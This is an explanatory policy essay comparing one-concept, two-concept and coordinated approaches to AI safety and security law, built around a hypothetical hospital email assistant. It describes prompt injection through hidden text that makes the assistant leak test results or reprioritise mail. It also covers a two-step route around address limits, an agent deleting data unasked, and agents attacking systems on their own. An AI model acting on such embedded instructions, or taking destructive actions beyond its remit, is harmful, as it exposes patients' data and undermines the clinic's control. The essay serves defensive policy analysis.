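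## Would AI rules be better with one concept or two?

Australia's drafters could write a single duty that covers harm from any cause, or separate duties for accidents and attacks. They could also keep the duties separate but require the people who carry them out to work together. All three options have defenders, and a hypothetical case helps to compare them.

Suppose a hospital clinic has an AI assistant that reads incoming email. It summarises each message for the nurses, marks the urgent ones, updates patients' records and sends routine replies. One morning, four emails go wrong:

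- A patient writes that a rash has gone but that the new tablets cause chest pain. The assistant's summary mentions only the rash.
- A thief asks about parking. Below the question, in white letters on a white background, is an instruction to forward the latest test results to the thief, and the assistant does so.
- A patient who is tired of waiting uses the same trick to make the assistant mark an ordinary request as urgent.
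- A laboratory that has mixed up two samples writes "please disregard our earlier results". The assistant deletes every result the laboratory has ever sent.

The thief and the impatient patient are using prompt injection. In advice for policymakers from July 2026, Rescorla explains that this works because a language model receives the user's instructions and the material it has to process as a single stream of text. Developers put markers between the two, but the model may still treat a sentence in an email as an order from the hospital. Researchers have found hidden requests for good reviews in 18 scientific papers, presumably meant for reviewers who have an AI read the papers for them. Nobody knows a reliable defence, and Rescorla thinks there may not be one for current kinds of model.

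The laboratory's email has the same effect, although nobody meant any harm. Email agents can also fail without anyone trying to mislead them. Rescorla mentions a Meta employee working on AI safety and alignment whose agent tried to delete all her messages.

### One concept: prevent the loss, whatever the cause

Leveson (2020), in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, a chapter of Bieder and Pettersen Gould's book, makes the case for a single concept. The argument runs roughly as follows:

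1. Safety is freedom from losses, and a loss is any bad outcome that the people with a stake in the system want to avoid.
2. Losses happen when the system gets into a hazardous state, such as running too fast, and conditions around it are bad enough.
3. Engineers can often keep the system out of that state without knowing whether a mistake or an attacker would have put it there.
4. They therefore need only one analysis, with attackers added to the list of possible causes.

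The definition of safety comes from the American defence industry after the Second World War. It is wider than Guide 51's because it counts a failed mission or a damaged reputation as a loss. Leveson treats "hazard" and "vulnerability" as basically equivalent.

Leveson's main example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. The loss was damage to the centrifuges, and the hazard was that they could spin too fast. A false reading from a broken sensor or a hostile program might lead an operator or a control program to speed them up at the wrong moment. A mechanical speed limiter would prevent the damage in both cases. Leveson concludes that intent matters little when engineers are trying to prevent a loss.

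The same method works for an aircraft's automatic brakes. Engineers first ask why the brakes might not engage after landing. For example, the wheels might slide on a wet runway without turning, so the brake computer registers the aircraft as still in the air. The engineers ask how an attacker could produce the same false signal only at the end. Leveson reports that about a hundred comparisons have all favoured this approach over older ones, but the chapter doesn't describe them. They also compared ways of analysing a system, not ways of writing a law.

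The main objection is that attackers adapt, and Stuxnet is an example. A speed limiter would not have stopped an earlier version, which closed valves to raise the pressure in the centrifuges.

Attackers can also choose when to strike. Wipf, in another chapter of the same book, gives typical figures for ambulance helicopters that navigate by satellite in poor visibility. Losing the signal is most critical at take-off and landing, which together take about 40 seconds of a 56-minute flight. Interference at a random moment therefore has about a 1% chance of falling within those seconds, but someone with a jammer beside the landing pad can target them every time.

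The theft of secrets is a further difficulty. Copying a model's weights doesn't change how the original works, so engineers who look for dangerous behaviour may see nothing wrong.

Leveson's definition can cover the theft of secrets if someone lists it as a loss. Likewise, the engineers could have listed high pressure as a second hazard. A limiter also has an advantage against attackers who adapt, because it doesn't depend on predicting their methods. An attacker who finds a new way to send the command still can't make the centrifuge exceed the limit.

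Rescorla similarly recommends that policymakers treat the model behind an AI agent as "maximally malicious" and limit the damage it can do, since nobody can fully protect it from prompt injection or from its own mistakes. If the hospital had stopped its assistant from deleting records or writing to unknown addresses, it would have prevented both the theft and the laboratory disaster without having to decide which of them was an attack.

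But these limits apply only to actions, so, as Rescorla notes, they can't stop an injection that only changes a judgement, such as the hidden request for a good review. The hospital bought its assistant partly to decide which emails are urgent, and removing that power would mean giving up much of the benefit. Even with them in place, the impatient patient would still jump the queue and the chest pain would go unmentioned.

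### Two concepts: different problems need different experts

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) divide AI risk by intent in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. By their definitions, a safe AI system avoids causing unintended harm, and a secure one withstands deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. In terms of the SEMA grid, they use the intent axis and ignore direction.

They argue that accidents and attacks have different causes and so need different tools. A rule that doesn't say which problem it addresses may lead a developer to use the wrong tools. They therefore want safety rules to emphasise robustness and testing before release, and security rules to require cybersecurity standards and incident response plans. They compare AI to a building, which needs both sound foundations and good locks, since better locks don't fix faulty wiring.

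Brooks and Coole support the claim about expertise in Bieder and Pettersen Gould's book. They drew on earlier studies of what corporate security staff and workplace safety staff need to know. Both groups manage risk using the same international standard, but their knowledge otherwise overlaps little. Safety staff learn about accidents, illness and human error, while security staff learn about crime and how to deter, detect and delay criminals. Brooks and Coole conclude that merging the professions "only dilutes their understanding and boundaries".

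This evidence is about workplaces, not AI. It also shows how the safety and security professions differ today, which doesn't prove that they have to. A university could train people in both subjects, although they would presumably know less about each.

Qi and colleagues add an argument for two concepts, based on nuclear diplomacy. American officials often found safety techniques easier to share with other countries than security techniques, which could reveal weaknesses in America's own systems. With two concepts, a government can be open about safety and secretive about security. Similarly, the hospital might publish the mistakes in its assistant's summaries to help other hospitals, but keep quiet about a prompt injection that still works.

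A separate concept of security also gives people a reason to fix a weakness before it hurts anyone. Critics of jailbreak research say that the bomb-making instructions people extract from chatbots are too crude to be dangerous. Qi and colleagues reply that the broken safeguard is itself a security failure. The same weakness could matter much more in a later, more capable model.

Some of the most important AI problems fall on both sides when safety and security are divided by intent. Lin and colleagues classify prompt injection as an attack, but they also say that a model may be easy to manipulate because its training made it too trusting, which they call a safety vulnerability. They accept that misuse often involves both subjects. Rescorla calls the line "somewhat blurry" and traces both kinds of failure to the same unpredictable behaviour. An agent that breaks into a system unasked is even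 harder to classify, because no person intended the attack.

Defenders of two concepts can answer that a distinction can be useful even when its boundary is unclear. Lawmakers can assign difficult cases to one side, as the EU did when it put inputs designed to fool a high-risk system under cybersecurity. The thief's email could then count as a security matter even if the remedy is better training. This reply works less well for the impatient patient, who is allowed to email the clinic and would be surprised to be called an attacker, and it doesn't work at all for the laboratory.

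### Two concepts with a duty to coordinate

Qi and colleagues want everyone who manages AI risk to name both safety and security aims explicitly, whatever definitions they prefer. They worry that a misunderstanding could go unnoticed. Researchers might call for "AI safety" rules and assume these will cover attacks. Officials from a field that separates safety from security might then write rules that cover only accidents.

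Qi and colleagues see signs of such neglect in what developers publish. In Meta's 2023 technical report on its Llama 2 models, "safety" appears 299 times and "security" five times, never in a discussion of AI security. Counting words is a crude test, because a developer can discuss attacks under the heading of safety. But they also say that the report, like those of other developers, seldom systematically examines the models' vulnerability to attack.

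Naming both aims doesn't ensure that anyone connects them. Johnson (2020), in *Assuring Safety and Security*, a doctoral thesis at the University of York, sets out a procedure for doing so. This is the full version of the Safety-Security Assurance Framework, whose links between IEC 61508 and the Common Criteria came up earlier. Under it, the safety and security teams keep their own methods but exchange particular information at agreed points:

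1. The teams agree on shared goals, a dictionary of terms and the points at which they will exchange information.
2. Each team plans its own analysis and works out what it needs to know from others.
3. Each team writes down why it considers the system acceptable, with the evidence.
4. Together, they record which attacks could cause which hazards, and which hazards could help an attacker.
5. They update these links whenever something changes.

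Johnson's opening example shows why agreeing on a dictionary matters. In 2014, the US Department of Homeland Security accidentally released 840 pages about Aurora, a weakness that lets attackers destroy power generators, after someone requested documents about an attack on Google that was also called Aurora. The generator weakness also shows why the teams need to record links in both directions, since attackers could exploit the relays that engineers had installed to protect the equipment.

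Johnson tried the procedure on an insulin pump. The safety team's case that the pump wouldn't deliver too much insulin depended partly on nobody being able to send it malicious commands. In October 2016, news came out that a real pump, the Animas OneTouch Ping, sent its messages unencrypted and had other weaknesses that could let an outsider trigger a dose. If a manufacturer had recorded which safety claims depended on security, its safety team could have seen at once which ones no longer held.

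In another case study, on hospital infusion pumps, Johnson found three links missing from published guidance. One concerned malware that blocks access to patients' histories. The guidance rated loss of access as a moderate hazard, but Johnson suggests it could be a major one, because doctors often can't treat patients without their histories.

Using the framework costs money. Johnson expects it to require more work and more documents, and says that hospitals or manufacturers would still need some people who understand both fields. The framework could also give a false sense of security if used badly. The evidence for it is limited, because Johnson evaluated only parts of it and compared it with rival methods mainly by reading about them.

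A more serious problem is that the framework doesn't settle who decides when the aims conflict. Suppose a hospital's security team wants to hold every email that contains hidden text until someone has checked it, while the safety team wants every message to reach a nurse within an hour. On a Friday evening, the security filter holds an email about chest pain because the patient's email program added invisible formatting. The teams may have discussed this possibility, but someone still has to decide which requirement takes priority.

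Johnson leaves such trade-offs to later research, and reports that people in industry kept asking who would be responsible if something went wrong. La Porte, writing in Bieder and Pettersen Gould's book, expects safety and security units to reach at least informal agreements. These may prevent conflict between the units, but a regulator can't easily inspect unwritten agreements.

Supporters can answer the objection about burden fairly well, because the teams can choose how often to exchange information. The American guidance on medical device security that Johnson used for the insulin pump has only three points of exchange. The framework gives no one the authority to settle disputes, but a law could require the hospital to name one person to settle them and record the reasons.

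The law could also give that person a priority rule. Brooks and Coole cite the principle that systems protecting life take precedence over security requirements, so the email about chest pain would be released. But the principle doesn't settle every dispute, because holding suspicious emails would also protect lives if a hidden instruction could change the dose in a patient's record.

### Three rules for one hospital

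Under each approach, the hospital might face requirements like these:

| Rule | What the hospital would have to do |
|---|---|
| **One concept** | List the losses it wants to avoid, from a missed heart attack to a leaked record. Stop the assistant from deleting records or writing to addresses that aren't in a patient's file. Measure how often urgent messages reach a nurse late, for any reason. |
| **Two concepts** | For safety, measure how often summaries omit something important, including for rare illnesses. For security, protect patients' data and have testers attack the assistant with hidden instructions. |
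| **Two concepts with coordination** | Do both sets of tests. Record which safety claims depend on which defences. Bring the teams together before launch, after each change to the model and after each new attack. Name the person who settles disputes. |

The single rule might miss a thief who combines permitted steps. The assistant is allowed to email only addresses in patients' files, so the thief first emails it to "correct" a patient's address and then asks for the test results. The assistant handles both kinds of request for real patients every day. A safety engineer could spot the problem, but a security specialist is more used to looking for it.

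Testing under two separate rules might miss the laboratory's email. Security testers would write hostile messages, and this email isn't hostile. Safety testers would compare summaries with the original emails, and the summary of this email might be perfect. Both teams could miss the deletion, much as testers of road-sign cameras could miss the teenager's band sticker.

By coordinating, the teams should catch the laboratory's email, provided the safety team asks what else an ordinary message could make the assistant do. But they might miss a change made outside the hospital. Rescorla counts five parties when a clinic uses software to transcribe a patient's visit: the patient, the clinic, the transcription company, the maker of the AI model and the company that runs the records system. The email assistant could have as many. If the maker replaces the model without telling the hospital, the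 two teams will have no reason to meet, and their test results will be for a model the hospital no longer uses.

No one has compared hospitals working under the three kinds of rule, so any choice between the rules rests on argument and small case studies. Rescorla's advice suggests that lawmakers don't have to make the same choice throughout. It covers safety and security in separate chapters because different things go wrong when someone is trying to cause trouble. Its main recommendation for agents, however, applies to both.

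A law could do the same. It could use one concept to limit what an assistant may do, since a block on deleting records works whatever prompted the deletion. It could use two for tests, because counting ordinary errors is different from searching for the worst attack. Coordination would then matter most where a measure that helps one aim harms the other, as with the held email.

Rescorla expects that agents will take years to become acceptably safe and secure, and suggests that governments fund research on the problem. Until then, a hospital that can take only one precaution should probably restrict what its assistant can send and delete. That would deal with two of the four emails, and the safety and security teams wouldn't first have to agree on how to classify them.
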